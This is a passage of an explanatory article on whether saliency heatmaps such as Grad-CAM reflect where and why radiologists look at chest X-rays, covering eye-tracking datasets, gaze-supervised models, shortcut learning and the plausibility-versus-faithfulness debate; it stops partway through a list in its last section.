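# Do saliency maps match how clinicians read medical images?

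## Heatmaps, gaze recordings and three meanings of alignment

A saliency map, or heatmap, is computed from a trained model and scores each region of a picture by its supposed influence on the model's output. In medicine the model is usually a classifier, a program that takes a chest X-ray, for example, and returns a score for each of several findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Developers lay the heatmap over the X-ray in colour, usually with red for the highest scores, and offer it as an explanation of the output. The red patch may cover a spot that a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) would also inspect. Concluding from this overlap that the model looks where an expert looks combines several claims that need different evidence.

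*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) shows the same chest X-ray several times with different overlays. One overlay shows where a radiologist looked while dictating a report on the X-ray. Another is a heatmap for a classifier that scores 14 labels, made with Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods in medical imaging. Both kinds of overlay are smooth and blurry, and the paper gives this similarity as one reason to expect them to agree. They have little else in common, because the gaze map comes from a camera that tracked the radiologist's eyes, whereas the heatmap is calculated from derivatives and doesn't record any movement over the image.

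### From a class score back to the image

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called channels or feature maps. Each cell of a grid contains a number measuring how strongly one learned pattern appears in that part of the image. The grids shrink as the image passes through the network. An image 224 pixels wide commonly ends up as a stack of 7 by 7 grids, which the network uses to compute its scores.

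Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, pointed out that in one type of network the score splits up by place. Such a network averages each of its last channels over the whole grid, multiplies every average by a weight that it learned for the class in question, and adds up the results. The order of adding makes no difference, so one can just as well apply the weights cell by cell first:

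$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the value of channel $k$ at one cell and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$. The resulting grid is the class activation map, or CAM. Its cells add up to the class score (apart from a constant factor, if the network averages where the formula sums), so it shows exactly how much each cell of the last grid contributed. It doesn't show exactly how much each part of the original image contributed, because each cell draws on an area of the image wider than the square beneath it.

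Many networks do not end in this convenient way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore replaced the learned weight with one that they could compute for any convolutional network, without retraining it:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is channel $k$, $Z$ is the number of its cells, and $y^c$ is the score for the class before the network converts it into a probability. The derivative measures how much the score would change if one cell changed slightly. Averaging the derivatives over the grid gives one weight per channel, and the weighted channels add up to a map as before. ReLU sets every negative number to zero. In a network of the type that Zhou and colleagues used, the method produces the ordinary CAM.

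A small case makes the last step visible. Take two channels of 2 by 2 cells, with weights 0.5 and −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap shows one hot corner and three blank cells. The blank cells counted against the class and together cancelled 1.5 of the 2 points that the hot corner added, but clipping removed their negative values from the map.

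Selvaraju and colleagues had a good reason to clip, because in a photograph of a dog and a cat, the negative cells for "dog" probably belong to the cat, and maps without clipping located objects less well. In chest X-rays, however, clipping can hide relevant evidence. A radiologist who wants to rule out fluid around the lungs checks their lower outer corners and treats sharp corners as evidence that there is none. If a network did the same, its Grad-CAM map for fluid would leave those corners blank even though they had influenced its prediction.

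The maps are also much coarser than they look. With a 7 by 7 grid on a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which all share a single value. On a detector 35 cm wide, that is a square 5 cm on each side, big enough to hold a small nodule, the rib that crosses it and the tip of a catheter. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and smooths the steps between cells. The smoothing adds no information, but it produces rounded contours that can seem to follow the anatomy. Zhou and colleagues blamed a 7 by 7 grid for one network's imprecise localisation in everyday photographs, and they removed layers from the network to get a 14 by 14 grid.

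### Other ways to compute a map

CAM and Grad-CAM belong to a larger family of attribution methods, the procedures that produce saliency maps.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method starts from a neutral baseline, often an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the real image. For each pixel, it accumulates the derivative of the score along the way and multiplies the result by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, so that all the contributions add up to the difference in score between the two images. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, which is awkward for X-rays because the sign of a collapsed lung is a dark region of air.

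Occlusion needs no derivatives. The method is usually credited to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which describes covering one part of the image after another with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output. A large drop in the score means the covered region mattered, unless the score fell only because the network was never trained on X-rays with grey squares on them.

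Attention maps show the weights that some networks compute for different parts of an image while processing it. Despite their name, which suggests human attention, these weights are only intermediate quantities in a calculation. In a transformer, which cuts the image into patches, they determine how much each patch contributes to the next layer's version of every other patch. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) compares the raw weights with "attention rollout", which multiplies them through the layers. Rollout gives the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so it cannot separate the evidence for pneumonia from the evidence for heart failure. A more serious problem, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes from earlier work on attention, is that quite different sets of weights can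 lead to nearly the same prediction.

### Recording where a radiologist looks

The gaze map in the opening example comes from the dataset described in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Five chest radiologists dictated reports on X-rays that were new to them while a camera below the screen recorded the position of one eye 1,000 times a second. Each radiologist first looked at 13 dots in turn so that eye positions could be converted to screen positions, and repeated this after every 25 cases in the main phase of the study. The average error was 0.44 degrees of visual angle, or roughly half a centimetre on the screen from where they sat.

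When people look at a picture, their eyes alternate between stops and fast jumps. A stop is called a fixation; it typically lasts a few tenths of a second, during which the viewer takes in detail. A jump from one fixation to the next is called a saccade. *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024), a review of 31 studies, uses the term scan path for the whole sequence. The REFLACX software separated fixations from saccades using thresholds on the eye's movement, including a speed of 35 degrees per second.

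Dwell time is the total time the eye spends in a region across all visits. Three fixations of 0.3 seconds each on the left lung base and a later one of 0.4 seconds give a dwell time of 1.3 seconds. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), a preprint, divided 41 chest X-rays into 4 by 4 grids and found that five radiologists had the longest dwell times in the four central squares, over the lungs and heart.

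To build a gaze map, researchers place a Gaussian (a round, bell-shaped spot that fades outwards) at each fixation, make its strength proportional to the fixation's duration, and add up all the spots. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues gave each Gaussian a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, a little over a centimetre on their screen. The blur represents measurement error in where the person was looking. Grad-CAM maps are blurry because they are computed on a coarser grid than the image, so similar blurriness is not evidence that the two maps agree.

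Adding up fixations to make a gaze map loses their order and purpose. A second spent on a heart border that turned out to be normal leaves as much colour as a second on a tumour. The raw recordings preserve the timing. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues found in the REFLACX data that fixations were most likely to fall inside an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it, which a finished gaze map cannot show. The recording conditions also matter. The radiologists had a single frontal view on a single screen, with no earlier X-rays or clinical history, which is less than they would have in practice.

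Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each label, whereas a gaze map records a single reading in which the radiologist looked for all abnormalities at once. To compare them, researchers must first decide how to merge the model's maps, and that choice can affect the result.

### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls a heatmap "aligned" with clinicians may mean that it covers what experts look at, that it covers what they mark as diseased, or, most ambitiously, that it reflects the reasons they would give for the diagnosis. These meanings are easy to confuse in conversation because an expert who sees pneumonia in the right lower lung will have looked there, can outline it, and will mention it when asked to explain the diagnosis.

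Where radiologists look nevertheless differs from what they mark as abnormal, even when the same person reads the same image. After each dictation, the REFLACX radiologists drew ellipses around the abnormalities they had found. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues correlated each gaze map with the ellipses from the same reading, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average over 96 X-rays was 0.380. A generic map, made by averaging the gaze over all the X-rays, reached 0.326. The gaze on a particular X-ray therefore gave some information about where the disease was beyond the radiologists' usual viewing habits, but not much. Part of the mismatch comes from comparing blurred spots with hard-edged ellipses, but most of it probably arises because radiologists have to search healthy tissue as well. A heatmap that perfectly reproduced either the gaze maps or the ellipses would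 average only 0.380 against the other.

A normal X-ray has no disease to mark, but the radiologist still has to look at it. In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2021) recorded one radiologist's gaze on 1,083 chest X-rays. In the paper's examples, the gaze settled on the whitish patch in a case of pneumonia but moved around a normal image without any focus. A heatmap that covered the whole chest on a normal X-ray would therefore match the radiologist's gaze well without locating any disease.

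Heatmaps are even less able to show clinicians' reasons, because many reasons are not locations in the image. In *Seeing through experts' eyes*, the journal version of the preprint on dwell times, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe how radiologists distinguish fluid in the lungs from pneumonia. They consider whether the white areas are symmetrical, how large the heart is, and whether the blood vessels look congested. These are comparisons and measurements. A heatmap can colour both lungs, but it cannot show that the radiologist's reason was the symmetry between them.

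Even when the reason for a classification lies in one part of an image, locating that part does not identify the reason. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, discuss a well-known heatmap for an X-ray that a classifier rated 85% likely to show pneumonia. The heatmap marks the area that contributed most, but it does not show whether the network responded to the feature a doctor recognises there or to some other pattern in the same pixels.

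### Plausibility and faithfulness

Research on explainable AI distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. Writing about language software in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation was faithful.

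Karargyris and colleagues built a network with a shared trunk and two branches. One branch classified the X-ray as normal, pneumonia or heart failure, and the other, trained on the radiologist's recordings, drew a gaze map. The network classified X-rays about as accurately as a plain classifier. Its gaze maps highlighted much the same regions as the radiologist's gaze, but the Grad-CAM maps did not clearly show the disease. They present this as a gain in interpretability.

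The drawn maps are plausible because the network was trained to make them so. If someone replaced the classification branch with one that gave random diagnoses, the other branch would still draw exactly the same maps. The map and diagnosis may be connected in the original network, since both branches share a trunk, but the map's likeness to a radiologist's gaze is not evidence that they are.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that neither human judgement nor labels supplied by people should play any part in testing faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If they are right, agreement with gaze recordings and agreement with marked disease are both evidence that a map is plausible, but they do not establish what the model used. Such agreement may still be useful,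 for instance if a plausible map helps a doctor find a lesion.

When a heatmap misses the pneumonia, the network may have relied on something else, or it may have relied on the pneumonia and the attribution method failed to show it. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish these two explanations. Highlighting outside the expected area may also be correct. In one of their examples, the map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted part of the leaf, which may have helped the classifier.

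Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by erasing the highlighted region to see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept degrees of faithfulness, and ask when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

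A saliency map supports the claim that a model and an expert have similar reasons for their readings only if the map faithfully shows what the model based its reading on, and that basis resembles the expert's.

The word "saliency" can add to the confusion because it has a second, unrelated meaning. In vision research, something is salient if it draws the eye, and "saliency prediction" means predicting where people will look. EML-NET and DeepGaze, both cited in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025), are models of this kind. They also produce heatmaps, but these predict human gaze and don't explain a diagnosis.

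Medical models now combine both uses. Lee and colleagues trained their model on more than 30,000 key frames of radiologists' gaze. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) shows two sets of heatmaps for its model, CoGaze. One set predicts where radiologists look and is shown beside real gaze recordings. The other consists of Grad-CAM maps for collapsed lung and tuberculosis. The paper describes both in terms of attention. If the predictions match the recordings, the model has learned the task it was given. A match between the Grad-CAM maps and the recordings would be more informative, though less so than in a classifier trained without gaze data.

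## The case that heatmaps can match expert looking

The claim that a heatmap can show expert-like reading goes back at least to 2017. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a classifier on nearly 99,000 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, and had it output a class activation map along with the probability. Software had extracted the training labels from radiology reports, so a label gave the disease but not its position. On 420 test images, the classifier agreed with the labels of four radiologists slightly better than the radiologists agreed with one another, with an F1 score of 0.435 against 0.387. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct; 1 is perfect.)

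The paper shows six maps with captions by a practising radiologist. For a patient with lung cancer, the caption reads, "The model correctly identifies both masses in the X-ray." For a patient with pneumonia, the radiologist wrote that the model detected disease in two lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis", which describes reasoning as well as location. Such maps are persuasive because the network was trained only on disease names, without locations, yet its maps picked out the spots a radiologist would point to. But Rajpurkar and colleagues did not compare the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists or count how many maps highlighted other areas.

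*Context Learning for Bone Shadow Exclusion in CheXNet Accuracy Improvement* (2020) similarly recommended CheXNet's maps because they "can help doctors deeply observe high-value areas". *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) had a radiologist evaluate some outputs. The map for one pneumonia case covered too much of the lung, but "the major findings are consistent with the findings of the radiologist". For another patient, the classifier correctly reported fluid around the lungs, but the map for fluid did not highlight the expected area. In *CXR-Net* (2021), two radiologists outlined the affected areas on X-rays of patients with COVID-19. The paper reports that the maps highlighted all of these areas in its two examples. This criterion is lenient, because a map that coloured both lungs completely would also meet it.

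In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues cite earlier researchers who took saliency maps as proof that a model was behaving as it should. Viviano and colleagues say they started their own work with the same assumption.

### The argument in full

Papers that present heatmaps this way seldom spell out the argument behind them. It runs roughly like this:

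1. A mass or a patch of pneumonia occupies a particular part of the X-ray, and a radiologist has to look at that part in order to report it.
2. A classifier that recognises the disease must take its evidence from the same part.
3. A classifier can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the disease in the training images, but it will fail wherever the two come apart.
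4. The heatmap shows which part of the image the score depended on.
5. A map that falls on the disease is therefore a reason to expect the classifier to work in other hospitals, and a map in the wrong place is a reason to reject the output.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, illustrate the danger of shortcuts with a well-known case from 2018. Networks that detected pneumonia very accurately on X-rays from one group of hospitals did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Pneumonia looks much the same in every hospital, but the networks had learned to recognise a metal token in the corner of the image, which differed between hospitals and so predicted disease indirectly.

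This example shows why the argument appeals to doctors as well as engineers. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks could spot the shortcut from a red area over the token in a single patient's heatmap. Testing on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not reveal it, because the token improves the score there too. *Deep Learning for Automated Screening of Tuberculosis from Indian Chest X-rays* (2020) offers its maps so that radiologists can check which region led to a correct or incorrect prediction.

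*Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020) gives examples of such checks on children's X-rays. One child had a consolidation (a part of the lung filled with fluid or pus) in the upper left lung. The classifier missed it, giving it a probability of only 26.3%, but the map for consolidation highlighted the area, and a doctor who inspected the map could have overruled the classifier. For another child, the classifier correctly gave a 99.9% probability that there was no consolidation. That child's map for consolidation highlighted the collarbone and the diaphragm.

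To use both maps correctly, the doctor has to recognise a consolidation in one highlighted area and ordinary anatomy in the other. The check can therefore help a reader who overlooked something or was unsure about it, but it offers little to someone who could not have read that area unaided. The classifier can also be right when its map is misplaced. A doctor who followed the rule strictly would have rejected the correct report of fluid around the lungs. Rejecting it might still be prudent if the classifier had reached it by a shortcut, but the map alone doesn't show whether it did.

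### Whether radiologists share a way of looking

A heatmap can match "expert looking" only if experts look at the same image in similar ways. The preprint of *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* tested this on the 41 chest X-rays from its dwell-time analysis, which the same five radiologists had all read. Lee and colleagues correlated the radiologists' gaze positions over the course of a reading. The average correlation was 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position, where 1 would mean that their eyes moved in step and 0 that their movements were unrelated.

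The preprint calls this moderate agreement, which seems fair. Squaring the two figures gives 0.30 and 0.34, so about a third of the variation in one radiologist's eye position is shared with another's. Some of this agreement may come from a routine that radiologists would follow on any X-ray. Medical schools teach a fixed order, abbreviated ABCDEF, which begins with the airways and ends with foreign material such as tubes and wires. Lee and colleagues would not regard that as a flaw in the measurement, because they define expert behaviour as whatever radiologists' examinations have in common and take the shared routine to express knowledge that a model could learn.

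### Masking what the radiologist did not look at

If radiologists' gaze is a good guide to the evidence, developers can train a classifier on gaze recordings rather than leave it to find the right parts of an image by itself. Moradizeyveh and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of eye tracking and machine learning. About half dealt with classification, and several aimed to make models both more accurate and easier to interpret.

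Ma and colleagues designed their eye-gaze-guided vision transformer (EG-ViT) to stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts when it has few training images. They had a radiologist with ten years' experience read 410 mammograms (breast X-rays) and recorded the radiologist's eye movements. They also used existing gaze recordings from three radiologists for 1,170 chest X-rays, 268 of which showed a collapsed lung.

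EG-ViT divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Ma and colleagues shrank the gaze map to the same grid, kept the 49 cells with the highest values, and set the numbers for the other 147 patches to zero. Most of the network therefore works with only the quarter of the image that the radiologist looked at most. Just before the last layer, the model brings back all the original patches to preserve context, so a token in the corner could still influence the result.

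On mammograms, EG-ViT correctly classified 92.8% of the test images as normal, benign or malignant, compared with 83.1% for a transformer of the same size without gaze data. But ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, reached 91.6% without gaze data. The test set was a fifth of the samples, about 83 images, so EG-ViT's lead over ResNet-50 amounts to one image. On the chest X-rays, gaze data raised the transformer's accuracy from 81.2% to 85.6%, but the area under the curve (AUC) hardly changed, at 0.745 without gaze data and 0.741 with it. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so gaze data did not improve the ranking of patients by likelihood of disease.

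The results depended on the mask's shape. When Ma and colleagues kept one square block around the most-viewed spot, accuracy on mammograms fell to 79.5%, below that of the transformer without gaze. They suggest the block cut out other places the radiologist had looked at. They also tried masks made from a network's own Grad-CAM maps, which left accuracy at 83.1%. This comparison favours gaze because it suggests that masking alone did not produce the improvement.

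To see whether gaze had removed the shortcuts, Ma and colleagues inspected the Grad-CAM maps by eye. The ordinary transformer's maps often highlighted the background or its edge, while EG-ViT's maps moved towards the breast tissue. They counted a significant improvement in 264 of the 410 mammograms. In 151 of these the map had shifted away from a shortcut, and in 113 it marked the radiologist's region more strongly. The 410 mammograms were the whole collection, most of which had been used for training, and the people who judged the maps had also built the model.

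### Learning the order of looking: GazeX

GazeX, the model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, learns from the sequence of fixations as well as their positions. Lee and colleagues built it on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text. They trained it on 2,442 of the REFLACX recordings and kept 590 for testing.

Lee and colleagues used the dictated reports to link gaze to particular findings. For each abnormality a radiologist mentioned, they took the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds, grouped them into clusters, and drew a box around the densest part of each cluster. They then overlaid the clusters on the X-ray one after another to make a short "attention video" of the inspection.

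The model had three training tasks. Given a written finding, it had to output the centre and box of each gaze cluster. It also had to connect the videos with the findings and the complete report, and to put a video's shuffled frames back in order.

GazeX also did well on several tests that do not involve gaze. Its reports on a large public collection of X-rays reached an F1 score of 0.460 across 14 findings. It answered 65.1% of questions about X-rays correctly, the best overall result in the comparison, although some competitors had up to 16 times as many parameters. Several of those larger models had not been trained on that set of questions, which makes the result less impressive. When asked to locate a finding described in words, GazeX performed about as well as models trained on boxes drawn around the disease. The regions it marked tended to be wider than the disease, which Lee and colleagues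 attribute to the broad gaze maps used in training.

GazeX missed 27% of the findings that a majority of the five radiologists had reported, while the radiologists themselves missed 20% on average. The radiologists had an advantage because each one's own report counted toward that majority.

GazeX matched the radiologists' gaze more closely than Qwen2-VL, the model it started from, did after training on boxes from the same gaze data. The centres of GazeX's predicted clusters correlated with the recorded ones at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL. On a measure of similarity between whole gaze maps, GazeX averaged 0.87 with the radiologists, who exceeded 0.90 among themselves. These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a comparison to a generic map. Fixations tend to fall on the lungs and heart whatever the X-ray shows (centre bias),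 so broad maps centred on the chest will resemble one another anyway.

Removing any of the three training tasks made the model's classifications worse, and removing either of the two built on the attention videos did the most harm. This supports the idea that the order in which experts look at an image contains useful information. But removing a task also reduced the model's training on X-rays, which could explain some of the decline.

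### Whether the diagnosis depends on the fixated evidence

Lee and colleagues describe the predicted regions and trajectories as "verifiable evidence artifacts" that a clinician can check against each finding. A clinician can see whether the marked region shows the disease, but it is harder to know whether the model depended on that region to produce the finding, because GazeX learned to output gaze-like regions as a task in its own right. Lee and colleagues measured how closely the regions resembled recorded gaze and how well the model performed, but they did not cover the regions to see whether the findings changed.

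*Eyes on the Image* (2025) trains a network even more directly to match radiologists' gaze. A small added component draws a 14 by 14 map, and training penalises differences between this map and the radiologist's gaze map. One penalty is based on the correlation between the two. The resemblance doesn't show that the diagnosis depended on the highlighted places, and the same is true of the gaze maps that Karargyris and colleagues trained their network to draw.

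Masking is more likely to change what a network relies on, because it withholds the rest of the image. However, it is unclear from the method's description whether EG-ViT also received gaze masks for its test images. If it did, a radiologist had to look at every image before the model could classify it, and the mask may have revealed part of the answer. In *FixationFormer* (2026), a model that received only the sequence of fixations and no image classified patients far better than chance on two chest X-ray datasets. But on the collapsed-lung dataset that Ma and colleagues used, gaze alone did not work, and adding it to the image did not increase accuracy.

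Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, avoid this problem by blacking out unviewed regions only during training and testing the network on complete images without gaze. Eight experts repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays, and the networks were trained on the gaze of four different panels drawn from them. Each panel's gaze improved the average F1 score by 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points over training without gaze, whereas no single reader's gaze gave a significant improvement. They then tested the networks on two outside datasets without retraining. On one, AUC rose by 1.9 to 4.2 points for all four panels. On the other, no panel made a significant difference, and the average result for single readers fell by 1.4 points. This is probably the best evidence that training on gaze can improve a classifier that later works without it, though the benefit did not carry over to both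 outside datasets.

Yet a network that learned only from viewed regions may still respond to other regions when it receives the whole image. Viviano and colleagues saw this in classifiers that detect an enlarged heart. They drew most of the diseased training images from one source and most of the healthy ones from another, then reversed the pattern in the test set, so a classifier that relied on recognising the source would do worse on the test. Training on images with scrambled edges raised the test AUC from 0.70 to 0.77. However, the resulting classifier's saliency maps highlighted the patients' shoulders, near the scrambled edges, more than the ordinary classifier's maps did. Viviano and colleagues think filters learned inside the unscrambled region can respond to similar patterns outside it.

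Their pneumonia experiment bears on whether better maps go with better generalisation. This time the shortcut was the direction the X-ray beam passed through the patient. The ordinary classifier relied on it so heavily that its AUC fell to 0.20 when the link between direction and pneumonia was reversed, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. One remedy trained the network to form the same internal representation whether or not the pixels outside the marked disease were scrambled. This raised the AUC to 0.68, but the maps overlapped the disease no better than before. Another remedy penalised sensitivity to pixels outside the disease. It produced the best overlap of all, but its AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

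In a toy dataset of crosses and boxes, by contrast, models with better maps also generalised better. The X-ray experiments used small datasets and extreme shortcuts, and Viviano and colleagues caution against concluding that the link never exists. However, they now doubt whether saliency maps can reveal an overfitted model.

Accuracy gains from gaze are also ambiguous because they may not mean that the model has learned to use the places where radiologists look. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, adding gaze supervision raised the F1 score for 14 findings by 1.5 points, even though only 0.71% of the training data included gaze. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether similar gains came from using the right parts of the image. They studied models that answer questions about photographs, which often guess from the wording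 of the question. Two earlier methods had tried to correct this by making the models more sensitive to image regions that people considered important, and both had increased accuracy considerably.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. For one of the methods, accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with the human regions, to 48.0% when they inverted the importance scores so that irrelevant regions counted most, and to 48.1% with random regions. The other method showed the same pattern. The extra training objective apparently helped by disrupting the models' tendency to guess from the question, regardless of which regions it promoted. Training with the human regions did make the models' sensitivity maps somewhat more human-like, but this didn't contribute to the gain in accuracy.

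Their test set was designed to penalize guessing from the wording, and chest X-ray classifiers may not behave the same way. But the control would be easy to adapt by training a medical model on gaze recorded from other patients' X-rays. The Grad-CAM masks that Ma and colleagues tried are a step in this direction, and the radiologist's gaze did better than the masks. If GazeX performed as well after training on mismatched gaze, its diagnostic results would no longer be evidence that it had learned where to look.

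## The case that a highlighted place is not a reason, and the defence of heatmaps

Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia, and its heatmap is red over the lower left lung beside the heart, where the radiologist also sees a white patch. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that the radiologist has learned much about the classifier from this, even if the map is accurate. Their argument runs as follows:

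1. A highlighted region contains several kinds of information, some relevant to the disease and some not.
2. The map shows that the region influenced the score, but it does not show which of its contents did.
3. Clinicians who see the map tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves.
4. Their belief that the model had a medical reason therefore comes from their own knowledge, not from the map.

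In the pneumonia example, at least three things in the red area could have raised the score. One is the white patch, an opacity where fluid or pus has replaced air, which would be the radiologist's reason. Another is the border of the heart. Pneumonia next to the heart can blur this border, and radiologists look for that sign, but a classifier could respond instead to the size of the heart, which has more to do with heart failure. The third is the fine texture of the image, which depends partly on the X-ray machine. Very sick patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so its texture could help predict pneumonia even though it is unrelated to the lungs.

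A classifier could produce the same map whether it relied on opacities, heart size or texture, especially when each cell of the map covers several centimetres of the chest. The consequences for patients would be very different, though. A classifier that recognises opacities has a good chance of working in another hospital. One that relies on heart size would raise false alarms in patients with heart failure, and one that relies on texture could fail when the hospital bought a new machine.

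Reliance on texture is a realistic worry. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes networks trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Networks could identify the hospital system and even the department from an X-ray almost perfectly, and the pneumonia classifier used this information. Unlike a metal token in the corner of the image, texture also covers the lungs, so a classifier can rely on it and still produce a map that falls exactly on the disease. A map in the right place therefore cannot rule out a shortcut, although one in the wrong place may expose it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that heatmaps are most likely to hide a model's weaknesses when they agree with clinical intuition.

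The third premise concerns people, and *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* contains a good example of what Ghassemi and colleagues mean. It shows Grad-CAM maps from four networks for one benign and one malignant skin lesion. The best network's maps seemed to emphasise the border. The paper connects this with dermatologists' ABCDE rule, in which B stands for border, and concludes that the network examines a lesion much as a dermatologist would. But the border is also where the colour changes and normal skin begins. The network could have responded to either, and the maps don't show whether it was applying the dermatologists' rule.

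Viewers who have no such rule may get little from a heatmap. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians studied heatmaps for a network that infers a patient's sex from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors do not know how to do this themselves, and the physicians could not name any clinically meaningful waveform that the network consistently reacted to. This fits the third premise, but the maps may also have been poor. The network processed ten seconds of heartbeats at once, which may have spread the highlighting over many beats.

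### Apparent understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, reach a similar conclusion in criticising post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure generates for a model that people cannot understand directly. They argue that such an explanation only approximates the model, so the reasons it gives need not be the ones that produced the output. Because understanding a model requires knowing how it actually works, they conclude that a user who receives a believable rationale gains only a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

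Babic and colleagues expect this to do harm because people combine explanations with their existing beliefs into a misleading story, and a simple rationale can make them overconfident. Changing a few pixels can also produce a quite different explanation, which would rightly make a doctor suspicious. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who can use several imperfect explanations to generate hypotheses and test them.

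Ghassemi and colleagues' first premise fits some methods better than others. They describe a second, simpler algorithm fitted to the outputs of the first, and point out that it must be imperfect because a perfect copy would be the model itself. A class activation map is instead exact about the cells of the network's last grid, but leaves out how the network arrived at their contents. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being false. This doesn't answer their objection, however, because the missing part is what would distinguish an opacity from a texture.

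Cinà and colleagues describe more precisely what is missing. They argue that people can use an explanation only if it has a defined meaning and a reliable translation into human terms, and that pixels have meaning only as part of a pattern. Because a heatmap does not identify the pattern, viewers have to translate the map by eye, with no guarantee that they are right. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the same photograph of a dog gives almost identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The husky map looks sensible only because viewers know what a husky looks like.

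They do not extend this criticism to every kind of data. If an explanation of a patient's risk score gives most weight to systolic blood pressure, a doctor knows what that means and can consider whether, for instance, a drug accounts for the reading. Cinà and colleagues therefore think critics who reject all such methods have generalised from a problem with images.

For images, they propose a test of whether a viewer has read a map correctly. Let $M$ be the attribution method, $f$ the model, $x$ the image, $y$ the output and $e$ the map in question, and let $\theta$ be the viewer's interpretation, for example "the map highlights an opacity". The interpretation is right if, across many images,

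$$M(f,x,y)\approx e\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \theta \text{ is true of } (x,y)$$

Testing whether a red patch corresponds to an opacity requires X-rays of clear lungs as well as X-rays with an opacity in that place. If some of the clear lungs produce the same patch, the patch does not always mean an opacity. An opacity is also not enough to produce the patch if many X-rays with one in that place show no patch.

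This test is only a sketch, and a working version would have to define when two maps count as similar. An interpretation could pass and still be wrong, because two features may always occur together. If every X-ray with an opacity came from the portable machine, the interpretations "opacity" and "portable-machine texture" would do equally well on the test. Telling them apart requires images in which one feature changes and the other stays the same, as in causal tests of heatmaps.

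### Whether plausibility should count

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, turn to the way researchers evaluate explanations. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) A common method is to measure how far a heatmap overlaps with the region that an expert considers important. Jin and colleagues advise against using such scores, either to compare attribution methods or to train them:

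1. An explanation should report how the model reached its output, so the model's own process is the standard for judging it.
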